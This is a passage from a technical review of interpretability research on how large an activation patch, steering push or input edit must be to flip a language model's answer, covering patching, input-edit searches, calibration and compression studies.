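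- **Sensitivity** is how far the damage turns the average state, measured as one minus the cosine.
- **Causality** is the share of failed answers that become correct when a patch restores the undamaged state at that layer.
- **Repair** is how much accuracy improves with an adapter, a small trained addition to the weights of a few neighbouring layers.

In Llama-3-8B, the difference between the states on damaged and undamaged text grew with depth, but patching corrected the most answers at layer 1. In Phi-3.5, the states of failed and successful answers differed most in layers 28 to 32, but patching worked best in layers 1 to 8. Across layers in both models, the size of the difference in states (sensitivity) was negatively correlated with the effect of patching (causality), with coefficients between −0.72 and −0.88.

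Adapters worked worst in the layers that these diagnostics pointed to. On maths problems that the models solved step by step, adapters did least harm in the deepest layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, an adapter in layers 8 to 11 lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. Labiosa and colleagues attribute this to an early adapter affecting every later layer, even when the input is undamaged. This problem does not apply to a causal margin, for which the experimenter computes a separate push for each prompt.

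The evidence for the correlations is limited. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each coefficient is based on the equivalent of only about three to five independent observations. Only two of the five models passed a check that patching all layers restores at least 80 per cent of failed answers. Gemma-2-9B, which had a positive correlation of 0.39, was one of the three that failed.

The early peak in patching is compatible with the late peak that Hu and colleagues found. A patch removes the whole difference at a layer, however large, and an early patch leaves most of the network to recompute the answer. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, allowed only a short step at one token. The patching map and the other two maps don't measure the step length needed for a flip, so they can't replace a search at each layer.

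Knowing which layers write an answer is not enough to predict whether an intervention will flip it. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions that contained a single wrong plus or minus sign. In five models, the strongest push towards the wrong sign came in the last quarter of the network for 70 to 100 per cent of the clear errors on each task. They then subtracted a direction that encodes the sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in new integration problems. In Phi-4, whose signs formed just as late, it flipped almost none. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contributed to the sign, and the written sign's median lead was 17.8 logits, several times larger than in the other models.

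### Choosing and reporting a layer

Raj chose layers on a validation set, kept apart from the test data. The procedure first tried every layer at one positive and one negative strength and found the layer where the two gave the most different behaviour. It then tested the nine layers around that one at eight non-zero strengths, four in each sign, and picked the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. This suits a search for the strongest effect. A study of causal margins can use the same two stages, but should choose the layer with the smallest median flipping dose:

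1. Divide the prompts into a selection set and a test set.
2. At every layer, or on a grid fixed in advance, record the state norm and derive the direction again from that layer's own states.
3. Search for the smallest flip at the same token position, up to the same maximum fraction of the norm.
4. Report the median margin at each layer in absolute and relative units, with the share of prompts that never flipped.
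5. Choose the layer on the selection set, then measure its margin again on the test set.

Testing only widely spaced layers can mislead if neighbouring layers differ. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than those for the surrounding layers. The researchers traced the problem to the normalisation at the input of layer 25, and most of the shortfall disappeared when they inserted the vector just after that step. An experimenter who tested only every eighth layer, including layer 24, would have underestimated how well steering works in that whole part of the network. The neighbours of any layer with unusually strong or weak results are therefore worth testing too.

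Choosing a layer and measuring its margin require separate data, because the smallest of many noisy measurements is usually too low. Suppose the true median margin is 10 per cent of the state norm at each of 32 layers, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The smallest of the 32 measurements will then average about 7.9 per cent, although no layer is easier to flip than any other. Measuring the chosen layer again on new prompts removes this bias. Agarwal and colleagues took a similar precaution by fixing their target layers on 1,000 discovery cases before testing interventions on 2,253 new ones.

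To measure how easily each answer flips at its most sensitive layer, an experimenter can instead take the smallest relative margin over all layers for each prompt. The experimenter must do the same for each random control direction, since otherwise the steering vector's margin would be the smallest of 32, while each control's would come from only one layer.

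## Measuring with patches and with edits to the input

A patch takes every new value from a real run on a second prompt, the donor, so it needs no steering vector. But the model might never produce the resulting mixture of old and new values on its own. The size of a patch is either how far a state moves towards the donor's state or how many parts the experimenter replaces.

### Part of the way to the donor

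Let $A$ be the state on the original prompt and $B$ the donor's state at the same layer and token position. The experimenter replaces $A$ with

$$h(\alpha) = A + \alpha\,(B - A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and looks for the smallest $\alpha$ that flips the answer. Multiplying it by $\|B - A\|$ gives the length of the step. Both numbers are worth reporting. If a donor at distance 20 flips the answer at $\alpha = 0.6$ and another at distance 60 flips it at 0.3, the lengths are 12 and 18, so the donor that needs the larger fraction needs the shorter step.

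States on the line between $A$ and $B$ can be shorter than both. If the two have equal length and are perpendicular, the midpoint has only 71 per cent of that length, and the next layer's normalisation scales it back up. To avoid such short states, Shinkle and Heimersheim use spherical interpolation. With $\theta$ for the angle between the two states, the direction is

$$\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\frac{A}{\|A\|} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\frac{B}{\|B\|},$$

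and the length changes evenly from $\|A\|$ to $\|B\|$. Here $\alpha$ is a fraction of the angle, so the experimenter has to compute the distance from $A$ separately.

### One boundary between two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used straight-line interpolation on Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the last token's state after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another, in 50 even steps, and measured how far the last layer's state moved. In one pair of prompts, Qwen2-0.5B continues "The house at the end of the street was very" with "quiet" and "The house at the end of the street was in" with "a". The last layer's state hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The gap between the logits of the two continuations followed a similar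 curve, so the answer probably flips during the jump.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. Between two dissimilar prompts they usually found one sharp boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer (units that let a signal through or block it) switched sign. Between similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly. They take this to mean that similar prompts share a region. The illustration uses only three pairs of each kind in one small model, and the contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

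They then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token extracts from English books. In models with random weights, the output changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$. The jump became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. Like the sharper switches at early layers, a steeper jump does not by itself mean a different causal margin.

They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Gemma may not be a real exception, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found clear plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating states instead of interpolating between them.

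In later work on GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the MLPs' sensitivity to their input rose sharply at the same point as the jump. More neurons also switched between positive and negative output there, per unit of distance, than elsewhere on the path. A pair of prompts without plateaus showed no such concentration.

Finlayson and colleagues mapped a two-dimensional surface through Llama states from English, Chinese and Greek text. The map had three basins, one for each language, and the English basin covered by far the largest range of angles. When basins are unequal, the size of the patch needed to move from one to another depends on which prompt is the donor. If two prompts differ only at the patched token, patching in either direction crosses the same boundary, so a boundary 70 per cent of the way from the English state to the Chinese one is 30 per cent of the way from the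 Chinese state to the English one.

### How few parts

The experimenter can instead copy the donor's values in full, but only for a few attention heads or neurons, and count how many it takes to flip the answer. Testing every set of four among 100 heads would take 3.9 million runs. A greedy search takes 394:

1. Patch each head alone, and keep the one that closes the logit gap most.
2. Patch each remaining head together with those already kept, and again keep the best.
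3. Stop when the answer flips.
4. Try to remove each kept head in turn, and drop any that the flip does not need.

If the heads' effects added up, this search would find the smallest set, because no other set of the same size could close more of the gap. But effects often interact. Suppose the gap is 3.9, head 1 closes 2.0 of it, heads 2 and 3 close 1.0 each, and heads 4 and 5 close 0.5 each. These effects add up, except that heads 4 and 5 together close 4.5, because a later layer responds only when both have changed. The greedy search picks heads 1, 2 and 3, which close 4.0. The last step can't drop any of them, so the search returns three heads, even though heads 4 and 5 alone would close the gap.

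Duplicated information causes the same problem. If two heads supply the same fact, replacing only one may have little effect, so the search passes over both. Ranking heads by gradient adds the error of attribution patching. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) starts from a gradient and the difference in activations between two sets of examples. It then revises, step by step, the set of neurons and the strength applied to each, which takes interactions into account.

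*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a group of neurons, so the minimum it reports is exact within that group. It used two-step questions, where the model needs an intermediate answer to reach the final one. The table covers only the questions on which replacing the whole group flipped the answer.

| Model | Questions | Smallest flipping set, range | Median | Questions with two flipping sets that share no neuron |
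|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 1 to 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 1 to 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 1 to 7 | 2 | 7 |

The last column counts only sets from which no neuron can be dropped. Such separate sets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the original answer's lead was below 4, and for 4 of the 13 where it was larger. A small flipping set is therefore weak evidence that those particular neurons normally produce the answer, especially when the original lead was small.

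Flipping the answer also doesn't show that a set of components can produce it alone. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) replaces the outputs of several heads at once with averages from donor prompts. It notes that success is an effect within the full model, because all the other components are still running.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead measured how many heads account for at least 90 per cent of a model's preference for the correct answer when all other heads are frozen. On a copying task, GPT-2 needed 61 heads, while a version trained to use fewer attention connections needed 9. Both numbers come from ranking heads individually, so smaller sets may exist.

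### Effective, faithful and minimal

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, avoided choosing parts one at a time. They multiplied each activation vector $h_i$ by $1 + \beta a_i$ and learned all the numbers $a_i$ together. One task used prompts that state a false fact, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany, and then ask for the capital. With $\beta = 1$ the model should prefer the correct answer $c$ ("Berlin"), and with $\beta = -1$ the wrong answer $w$ ("Paris"). Write $z^+$ and $p^+$ for the logits and probabilities in the first case, $z^-$ and $p^-$ for those in the second, and $p$ for the original probabilities. For one prompt, training then minimises the sum of three penalties:

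$$\begin{aligned}
&\max(0,\, z^+_w - z^+_c + m) + \max(0,\, z^-_c - z^-_w + m)\\
&\quad + \lambda_F\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^+\,\|\,p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^-\,\|\,p)\right] + \lambda_M \sum_i |a_i|.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line, which is zero only if the preferred answer leads by at least $m$ in both cases, makes the intervention effective. The KL terms make it faithful, meaning that it does not affect other tokens. The last term makes it minimal by pushing most of the $a_i$ towards zero. Stoehr and colleagues treat any $a_i$ with absolute value below 0.01 as zero and count the rest.

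These aims conflict, so the researchers varied the weights and, for each pair of aims compared, kept the solutions that no other solution beat on both. In GPT-2 Small, scaling and learned steering vectors each produced about half of the best compromises between effectiveness and faithfulness, but scaling produced about 85 per cent of those between effectiveness and minimality. Scaling also requires learning far fewer numbers. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, with one intervention per layer and token, it has 912, compared with 1,459,200 for steering vectors. The steering vectors fitted the training prompts better but lost much of that advantage on new ones.

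The size of $a_i$ equals the length of the change as a fraction of the length of $h_i$. The last penalty adds up these sizes instead of counting the nonzero ones, because a count is hard to optimise, so the method doesn't guarantee the smallest number of changed parts. The KL terms also cover the two answer tokens, so they penalise the flip itself along with the side effects.

### Flips through a borrowed pathway

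A patch may flip the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The risk is greatest when the experimenter patches only one direction of the state and uses a search to choose it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with subject gender and verb number.

Suppose that a model's state has one coordinate for gender, which no later layer uses, and a second for grammatical number. The verb is plural if the second coordinate is above zero. With invented values, "The man" is at $(-1, -0.5)$ and "The woman" is at $(1, -0.5)$, so both subjects take "is".

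Now suppose we replace the man's value along the diagonal direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the woman's. The two states differ by $(2, 0)$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$ along $u$, so the patch adds $(1, 1)$. The new state is $(0, 0.5)$ and the verb becomes "are". The original states differ only in gender, but the patch also changes the number coordinate, which makes it seem that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural.

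The flip is real, and its length is still an upper bound on the causal margin, which is 0.5 in this example. But the explanation is wrong, because copying the woman's whole state would have left the verb singular.

Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates two groups of inputs and another that steers the output. They prove that a linear method can combine the two directions under fairly mild conditions. Suppose the groups are at least $2\delta$ apart along the first direction and flipping any state takes a push of at most $K$ along the second. The method must then magnify differences between the groups by a factor of $K/(2\delta)$. It magnifies differences within each group by the same factor, so the groups must be tight enough that those differences don't also cause flips.

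They then found parasite features in real models, using a search that rotates the state and stretches two of its dimensions. In Pythia-1B, a direction learned this way made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. That result is implausible, but their second case had seemed plausible, since a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that models adding two-digit numbers store a "carry the one" signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the learned patch behaved as if it controlled this signal. When the patch worked, copying the signal's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81.

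To check the mechanism, they moved prompts to many points in the learned two-dimensional plane. Inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the perpendicular one. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. Removing the carry plane from the state lowered accuracy on additions only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Other components may have compensated, so this is strong but incomplete evidence that the model doesn't use the plane. The same search could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

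Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a special case of such patches, in which the first direction has no effect on the output, and argued that any patch using such a direction is misleading. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a faithful representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using them doesn't make a patch wrong. Sutter and colleagues accept that using an ignored direction is not a problem in itself, but they object to linking two causally unrelated directions, even if the model uses both for other purposes. This objection answers Wu and colleagues in the gender case, where the concepts are plainly unrelated. It is harder to apply when nobody knows which concepts the model connects, as in much of interpretability research.

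### Edits to the text

A user can change a model's input but not its hidden states. Text changes in whole tokens, so the size of an edit has no exact equivalent to the length of a vector. There is no prompt halfway between "The key" and "The keys", so bisection can't be used to find the smallest edit that flips an answer. The search also grows quickly with the number of tokens replaced. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace one token and about 475 billion ways to replace two.

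The simplest measure of an input edit is the number of tokens it changes, but this gives the same score to every prompt that one replacement can flip. The distance between the old and new token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, gives a finer ranking. Readers usually care about how close the two prompts are in meaning, but a human or another model has to judge that. These measures often disagree. Inserting "not" changes one token and reverses the meaning, while rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" can change several tokens and keep the meaning the same.

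Minimal contrastive editing is an early method for finding small changes to a text that alter a classifier's label while keeping the text fluent. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) trained a second model to fill in masked parts of a text so that the label would change, and searched for the smallest portion they had to mask. The size of the resulting edit is an upper bound on the minimum needed, because another editor might make fewer changes.

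In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) tested minimal edits on a BERT model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In each of 500 reviews, they replaced one token at a time with its nearest neighbour, measured by the angle between embeddings, and recorded the five replacements that shifted the embeddings least. These were mostly punctuation marks and numbers, while rare words produced larger shifts. The difference between the model's representations of the original and edited reviews grew from layer to layer, except at the last.

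Conti and colleagues did not test whether the labels changed, so their smallest edits are not causal margins. They expect that replacing a comma or a number will seldom affect a review's sentiment. One of their examples shows that a small embedding distance doesn't guarantee a similar meaning. The nearest neighbours of "ashamed" were "embarrassed", "proud" and "shame", in that order. Replacing "ashamed" with "proud" is a smaller edit by this measure than replacing it with "shame", but much more likely to flip a judgement of sentiment.

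### Tokens against activations

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, compared the two kinds of change directly by using each to try to make Pythia-70M continue a random text with specific, randomly chosen tokens. Fort first replaced tokens at the start of the text, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping the best choice before moving to the next. Separately, Fort used gradients to change the vectors of the first tokens just after the embedding layer. An attempt counted as a success only if every target token became the model's top choice.

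Controlling each output token took about 8 replaced input tokens, averaged over targets of different lengths. Forcing a single output token took 11.7 replacements, and forcing four took 33.4. The token search was greedy, so smaller sets of replacements may exist. Changing the activations of a single token controlled about 24 output tokens, so each needed about 1/24 of a token's activations.

Fort explains the difference by counting how much information each kind of change can carry:

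| | Replacing tokens | Changing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Bits available at each position | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens controlled per position | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits needed per output bit | 8.3 | 21.7 |

Choosing one of 50,304 tokens takes $\log_2 50{,}304 = 15.6$ bits. An activation vector in this model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. If every input bit had the same influence, changing one activation vector would control 525 times as many output tokens as replacing one input token. The measured ratio was about 200. Fort considers this close for such a simple theory, and notes that the model probably doesn't use all 16 bits. The predicted ratio would match the measured one if the model used about 6 bits of each number.

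The count is based on the idea that each possible continuation occupies a region of the input space. In a space with many dimensions, a region can border many others, so a small change to the input may be enough to reach almost any continuation. When the space has fewer dimensions than there are possible continuations, most regions can't border each other.

The dimension of a model's vectors does not fully explain how many output tokens can be controlled per position. That number rose to 128 in Pythia-1.4B, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions, but fell to 105 in Pythia-2.8B, whose vectors have 2,560. It was only 43 in Phi-1, which has the same dimension as Pythia-1.4B.

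Fort's 1/24 measures how many numbers the experimenter must control, not how far those numbers must move, because the optimiser could move the activations any distance. Forcing one particular token out of 50,000 is also much harder than making the model prefer "are" to "is". A model could therefore be easy to control by Fort's measure and still have a large causal margin on an ordinary question.

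### Rewrites that should not matter

Edits that keep the meaning are a different test, because the correct answer stays the same and any flip away from it is an error. Such edits can change a model's internal activity considerably. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) compared features sensitive to a prompt's wording with features stable across wordings. On a set of easy science questions, polite phrasing raised the sensitive features' activity by 108 per cent and their influence by 17 per cent. Random changes raised activity by 155 per cent and influence by 55 per cent. These are correlations, so they do not establish that the sensitive features caused any wrong answers.

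Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used patches to test for causes. They took 677 school mathematics problems and changed either the characters' names or how the numbers were written, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the rewritten version. For 60 flipped problems per model, they then copied the original run's states into the rewritten run at the tokens that differed, one layer at a time.

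| Model | Flips after changing names | Flips after rewriting numbers | Restored by a patch | Restored by removing one MLP's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

The flip rates count only changes from right to wrong. A model that is generally unstable would also change some wrong answers to right ones, so its accuracy would fall by less than these percentages.

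Han and colleagues conclude that the failures are localised in Llama but spread across many layers in Mistral and Qwen. This is hard to accept as it stands, because removing the output of just one layer's MLP restored the correct answer on nearly half of Qwen's problems (last column).

The zero for Qwen is odd for another reason. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, copying in the original states at every changed token at the bottom of the network recreates the original prompt, so it must restore the original answer. A patch after the first few layers should still succeed fairly often. The low figures may therefore partly reflect how the patches lined up the two texts, since rewriting "60%" can shift every later token. A useful check is to patch all the differing states at once and confirm that the original answer returns before drawing conclusions from layers where a smaller patch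 fails.

The study also tested whether applying a fixed steering vector at chosen layers could repair the flips. The vector was the average difference between the model's states on the original and rewritten problems. It restored 12.2 per cent of flipped answers in Llama, 7.2 per cent in Qwen and 5.2 per cent in Mistral. In Llama, patches from each problem's own original had restored 72 per cent of the 60 flipped answers tested. Most of what those patches corrected was therefore specific to each problem, and averaging over many problems lost it.

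## What the measured size predicts

Measuring a causal margin takes many runs of the model, while measuring the logit gap takes one. For forecasting, the extra runs are worthwhile only if the margin predicts something the gap doesn't, such as whether an answer is correct or whether it stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

### What a margin can add to the gap

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, worked out for image classifiers when a stability test can beat the plain output. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the change that a perturbation makes to the whole vector of logits. For a rival $j$ to overtake the top class $y$, it must gain at least $\gamma$ on it, so $\Delta_j - \Delta_y \ge \gamma$. Two entries of a vector can differ by at most $\sqrt2$ times its length, which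 gives

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|.$$

A flip therefore depends on the gap, which is known without any perturbation, and on how far the logits move. Stability can help identify errors only if, among images with the same gap, the logits move further on the misclassified ones. A causal margin is roughly the gap divided by the rate at which a step closes it, so likewise only that rate can add information beyond the gap.

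Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each image, including small rotations, blur and JPEG compression. Among images with similar gaps, the movement of the logits identified errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. In every family of models, a score based on stability identified errors less well than the top class's probability did. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, the deficit was 0.057, and the stability score took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

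Stability did help where the classifier's confidence was misleading. It scored 0.83 at separating attacked images from clean ones. The top probability scored 0.37, which is worse than chance, because the attacks made the classifier more confident. Stability also beat the gap on noisy photographs, but not on photographs corrupted in other ways. These perturbations were fixed in advance, so a margin measured in the worst-case direction could perform differently.

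### Correct answers

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, used flip sizes to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. Their method, CCPS, works as follows:

1. For each token of the answer, take the last hidden state and compute the direction in which the loss on that token, $-\log p$, rises fastest.
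2. Push the state along this direction by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and recompute the logits each time.
3. Record 75 features, including the smallest push that changed the top token, the original logit gap, the entropy of the original probabilities, and statistics of the perturbed outputs.
4. Feed the features to a small network, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, which outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

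The tests of CCPS used four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and exam questions from the benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The main measure was calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. CCPS reduced this error by about 55 per cent on average compared with the strongest earlier method. The reduction ranged from 9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on open-ended questions to 88 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU-Pro. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, rose by 6 percentage points on average. On open-ended questions, however, an earlier method based on fine-tuning had a higher AUROC for two of the four models.

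We can't tell from these results how much the flip size contributed. The paper has no ablation that removes this feature or compares all 75 features with the unperturbed ones alone. It reports only SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from each feature. A larger flip size consistently raised the predicted chance that the answer was correct, but any feature that closely follows the logit gap would do the same. The paper also doesn't compare its method with the plain logit gap. The lower calibration error doesn't establish that the flip size helped, because fitting a curve that converts the gap into a probability can also lower calibration error without adding information.

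There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from this feature on multiple-choice questions. With $a$ for the chosen token and $w_k$ for the unembedding row of token $k$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\sum_{k\neq a} p_k\,(w_k - w_a).$$

If one rival $b$ holds nearly all the remaining probability, the push points along $w_b - w_a$, and the flip size is the exact last-layer distance $g/\|w_a - w_b\|$. Four answer letters form six pairs, so in this case the flip size is the logit gap $g$ multiplied by one of at most six constants. When several rivals share the remaining probability, the push points between their directions and usually has to be longer than the exact distance.

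The grid loses further information because it records true distances of 0.5 and 3.9 both as 4, although the logit gap would distinguish them.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines a related "safety margin" as how far the last hidden state can move before the output probabilities change too much. It presents this margin as a measure of how resilient the prediction is, distinct from its probability. Testing whether the margin predicts errors better than the gap does would require a matched comparison.

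*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) makes a comparison that CCPS lacks, between a hallucination detector trained on unperturbed hidden states and one that also uses the changes in those states caused by perturbing keywords. Adding these changes raised AUROC by 0.016 for a Llama model, 0.018 for a Mistral model and 0.091 for a Qwen model. They helped most clearly when the detector was applied to new subject areas. Perturbations can therefore provide information that the original states lack, or at least that the detector couldn't extract from them. But these features don't measure how large a perturbation is needed to flip the answer.

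### Rewording

Hu and colleagues tested what predicts whether a reworded question will turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of 500 MMLU questions correctly. It was then given six reworded versions of each of those 399 questions and got 193 of the 2,394 versions wrong. Gemma 4 31B got 185 of 2,568 wrong.

They began with a straight-line estimate of the boundary. Let $m_j$ be the logit gap between the correct option and wrong option $j$ on the original question, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of that gap with respect to the last token's state at layer 32 of 64. If the rewording moves this state by $\delta$, the estimated new gap is $m_j + g_j^\top\delta$. The risk score is

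$$R = \max_j \frac{-g_j^\top \delta}{m_j},$$

which exceeds 1 when the estimate predicts a flip.

They compared this score with the plain logit gap and with a model that uses three numbers: the gap, the distance between the original and reworded states at one layer (the displacement), and the factor by which that distance grows by a later layer (the gain). For Qwen, the layers were 52 and 54.

| AUROC for predicting a failure | Qwen3-32B, MMLU | Gemma 4 31B, MMLU | Qwen3-32B, ReClor |
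|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line estimate at mid-depth | 0.683 | not reported | not reported |
| Logit gap on the original question | 0.869 | 0.787 | 0.956 |
| Gap, displacement and gain | 0.953 | 0.910 | 0.926 |

(For MMLU, each test used questions and a kind of rewording that the fit had not included. ReClor is a set of logical reading questions, to which the researchers applied the model fitted on MMLU.)

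The straight-line estimate ranked failures less accurately than the gap alone did, and $R$ almost never exceeded 1, although 193 answers flipped. One likely reason is that a rewording can move the state too far for the gradient to remain accurate, especially if the state starts on an activation plateau. The estimate also covers only the last token, but a rewording changes the states at other tokens too, and these affect later layers through attention.

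Later measurements on ReClor suggest that the second problem can be the larger one. At layer 54, Hu and colleagues copied the last token's state from the reworded question into the run on the original. The straight-line estimate of this patch's effect on the gap was off by 0.18 logits on average, while the patch's actual effect differed from that of the full rewording by 0.39. Nobody has made the same comparison at layer 32, where the change passes through 32 later layers, compared with ten at layer 54.

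Late-layer gradients can help predict failures. With a model refitted on ReClor, adding the layer-54 gradient raised AUROC from 0.974 to 1.000, though this result is based on only 14 failures. The calculation also requires the correct answer and the model's states on both versions of the question.

The three-number model is similarly limited as a forecast, because computing the displacement and gain requires running the reworded question through 54 of the 64 layers, and running the remaining ten would reveal the answer. Hu and colleagues also chose these layers using the same benchmark, so 0.953 may be somewhat too high. On ReClor, the plain gap did better than the transferred model, which predicted a failure rate of 10.0 per cent when the actual rate was 2.5 per cent. With 15 failures among 604 rewordings, the difference in AUROC between the two is uncertain.

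The displacement and gain help explain which rewordings of a question a model fails on. A single number for the original prompt, such as the logit gap or a causal margin, can't do this because it is the same for all six rewordings. For 92 questions, Qwen failed on some rewordings and succeeded on others. In pairs of one failure and one success on the same question, the failure had the larger displacement 68.0 per cent of the time and the larger gain 77.8 per cent of the time.

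Hu and colleagues did not search for the shortest flip on each question, so they did not compare a measured causal margin with the gap. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) supports the gap as a predictor. It tested six models on French questions with small edits, and correct answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of questions where the top two options had the closest probabilities.

### The same rewording in another answer order

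Hu and colleagues also rotated the answer options through four orders. They kept the 189 questions that Qwen answered correctly in every order before rewording. These questions had 538 rewordings, making 2,152 combinations of rewording and order. Qwen failed on 37 combinations, which involved 32 rewordings. It failed on 28 of those rewordings in only one order, on three in two orders, on one in three orders and on none in all four.

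If the failures had been independent, about one rewording would have failed in more than one ordering of the options. Four did, which suggests that some rewordings are consistently harder, but the order of the options also mattered a lot.

The internal correction also depended on the order. At layer 54, the researchers replaced the attention output on the reworded question with that on the original, both in the current order. This corrected 16 of the 37 failures. Random changes of the same length corrected none in 148 attempts, and changes taken from other questions with the same correct letter corrected 10 in 148. When they instead inserted the output from the original order into a rotated question, the model chose the old letter in 24.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent without the patch. (This patch was typically five times as long as the matching one.)

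A causal margin measured on one prompt therefore applies only to that prompt, with its options in that order. To describe how hard it is to flip a model's answer, an experimenter should measure the margin with the options in several orders and report the spread.

Kalita and Singh's inequality gives a guarantee based on the gap that takes less work to obtain. To apply it to language models, an experimenter would take 99 prompts, apply the same set of rewordings to each, and record $\sqrt2$ times the largest movement of the logits for each prompt. The threshold is the 95th smallest of these 99 values. For a new prompt from the same source, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that its gap exceeds the threshold and one of the rewordings still flips the answer. The method requires no correct answers and no rewordings of the new prompt. In Kalita and Singh's image experiments, the guarantee held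 in all 84 runs.

### Compression and rounding

Compressing a model, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits, changes its output probabilities from $p$ to $q$. The total variation between $p$ and $q$, $\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$, is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others.

Suppose that the top token changes from $a$ to $b$, so that $q_b \ge q_a$. Let $\delta$ be the original gap between the top two probabilities. Since $b$ was at best the runner-up,

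$$\delta \le p_a - p_b \le (p_a - q_a) + (q_b - p_b) \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

The last step holds because no token can gain or lose more probability than the total that moves. A flip therefore needs a total variation of at least $\delta/2$. In Schiffman's sentence, "is" leads "are" by 0.45, so at least 0.225 of the probability must move before "are" can become the top token.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* extends this to the share of tokens that flip in a whole text. For any threshold $h$,

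$$\text{flip rate} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{h},$$

where $F(h)$ is the share of positions with a gap below $h$, and $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the average total variation. If 5 per cent of positions have a gap below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.01, at most 15 per cent of tokens can flip.

Real compression flips far fewer tokens than the bound allows. Across 802 compressed or perturbed versions of 19 models, the flip rate was close to the average total variation. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and for 95 per cent of versions the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. In the example, about 1 per cent of tokens would flip. In the subset of tests with high-precision logits, the bound held at all 2.76 million flipped positions, but the actual flip rate was a median of only 16 per cent of the bound.

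The bound does not imply a ratio near one. The paper explains the ratio by treating compression as random noise of equal strength on every logit. The number of flips then depends on how many positions have a logit gap close to zero. The ratio predicted from the original model's probabilities and the measured size of the disturbance had a median error of about 3 per cent.

The paper also registered predictions before collecting new data. On computer code, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. In a second test with three new models, 37 of 38 checkpoints compressed with standard tools stayed in the expected range, but the median ratio on code fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo. Using a ratio measured on one text to predict flips on another gave median errors of 9.5 to 15.6 per cent, compared with 34 to 53 per cent for a prediction based on KL divergence.

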